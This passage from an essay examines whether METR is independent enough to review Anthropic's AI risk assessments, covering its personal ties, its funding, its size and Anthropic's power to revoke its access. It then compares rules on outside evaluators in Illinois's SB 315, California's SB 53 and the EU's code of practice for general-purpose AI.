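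The essay's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Friendship can affect even a reviewer with no financial interest, because it is unpleasant to tell a friend that their work is dangerous.

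The essay also traces some of METR's money back to people connected with Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this cannot be proved. These links show how hard it is to find AI safety funding that has no connection to the developers, but not that anyone used the money to influence METR.

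The best evidence against both objections is METR's published reviews. In May, METR said that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research, and its October review was at least as critical. METR is therefore willing to criticise its friends' work. On the other hand, it has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all five of its reviews, though in October only as its best guess. That could be because Anthropic was right each time, or because METR finds it easier to criticise an argument than to call a friend's company dangerous. We can't tell which from the reviews alone, so a second opinion from people without these ties would be valuable.

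METR is also small. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Bot Mutiny reports that for the November assessment, METR held about fifteen interviews and had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, a little over six months of one person's work. That can be enough to examine a few key claims, and auditors of all kinds work from samples. But the comparison with bank supervisors suggests something closer to monitoring everything Anthropic does, and six months of work is nowhere near enough for that. Anthropic's other evaluators add staff, but not all of them are independent, since Anthropic pays Accenture.

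Anthropic can revoke METR's access if it dislikes METR's work. Gyges considers this the least important objection, but it is the hardest for METR to answer. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public, which might embarrass Anthropic, but METR would have no legal power to stay. Gyges argues that Anthropic could have given a real auditor enforceable powers by contract.

METR depends on developers' permission for most of its evaluations. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, 12 came from partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download. METR could test those models without permission, but it could not see how the companies had trained them or used them internally.

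### What the law requires

Legislators can make outside review compulsory, so that a developer can't end it after a bad result. Illinois enacted such a law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

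Compulsory audits deal with only one of the five kinds of influence. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, the auditor still has an incentive to keep the developer as a client. The auditor also needs to see enough of the system to find problems, and the public needs to learn enough about the results to judge them. An annual audit may also miss models that a developer starts using and replaces between audits.

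The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed rules on external evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests. The code counts evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control their conclusions. Evaluators also need relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

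The code also covers research after a model's release. Signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and not to retaliate against them for testing it or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. A developer can delay publication to deal with a problem, but normally for no more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators more than the ones METR accepted for its October review, which included a veto, but evaluators would see far less of the company than METR's embedded team does.

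A signatory may release a model without an external evaluation in two cases. The first is when it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
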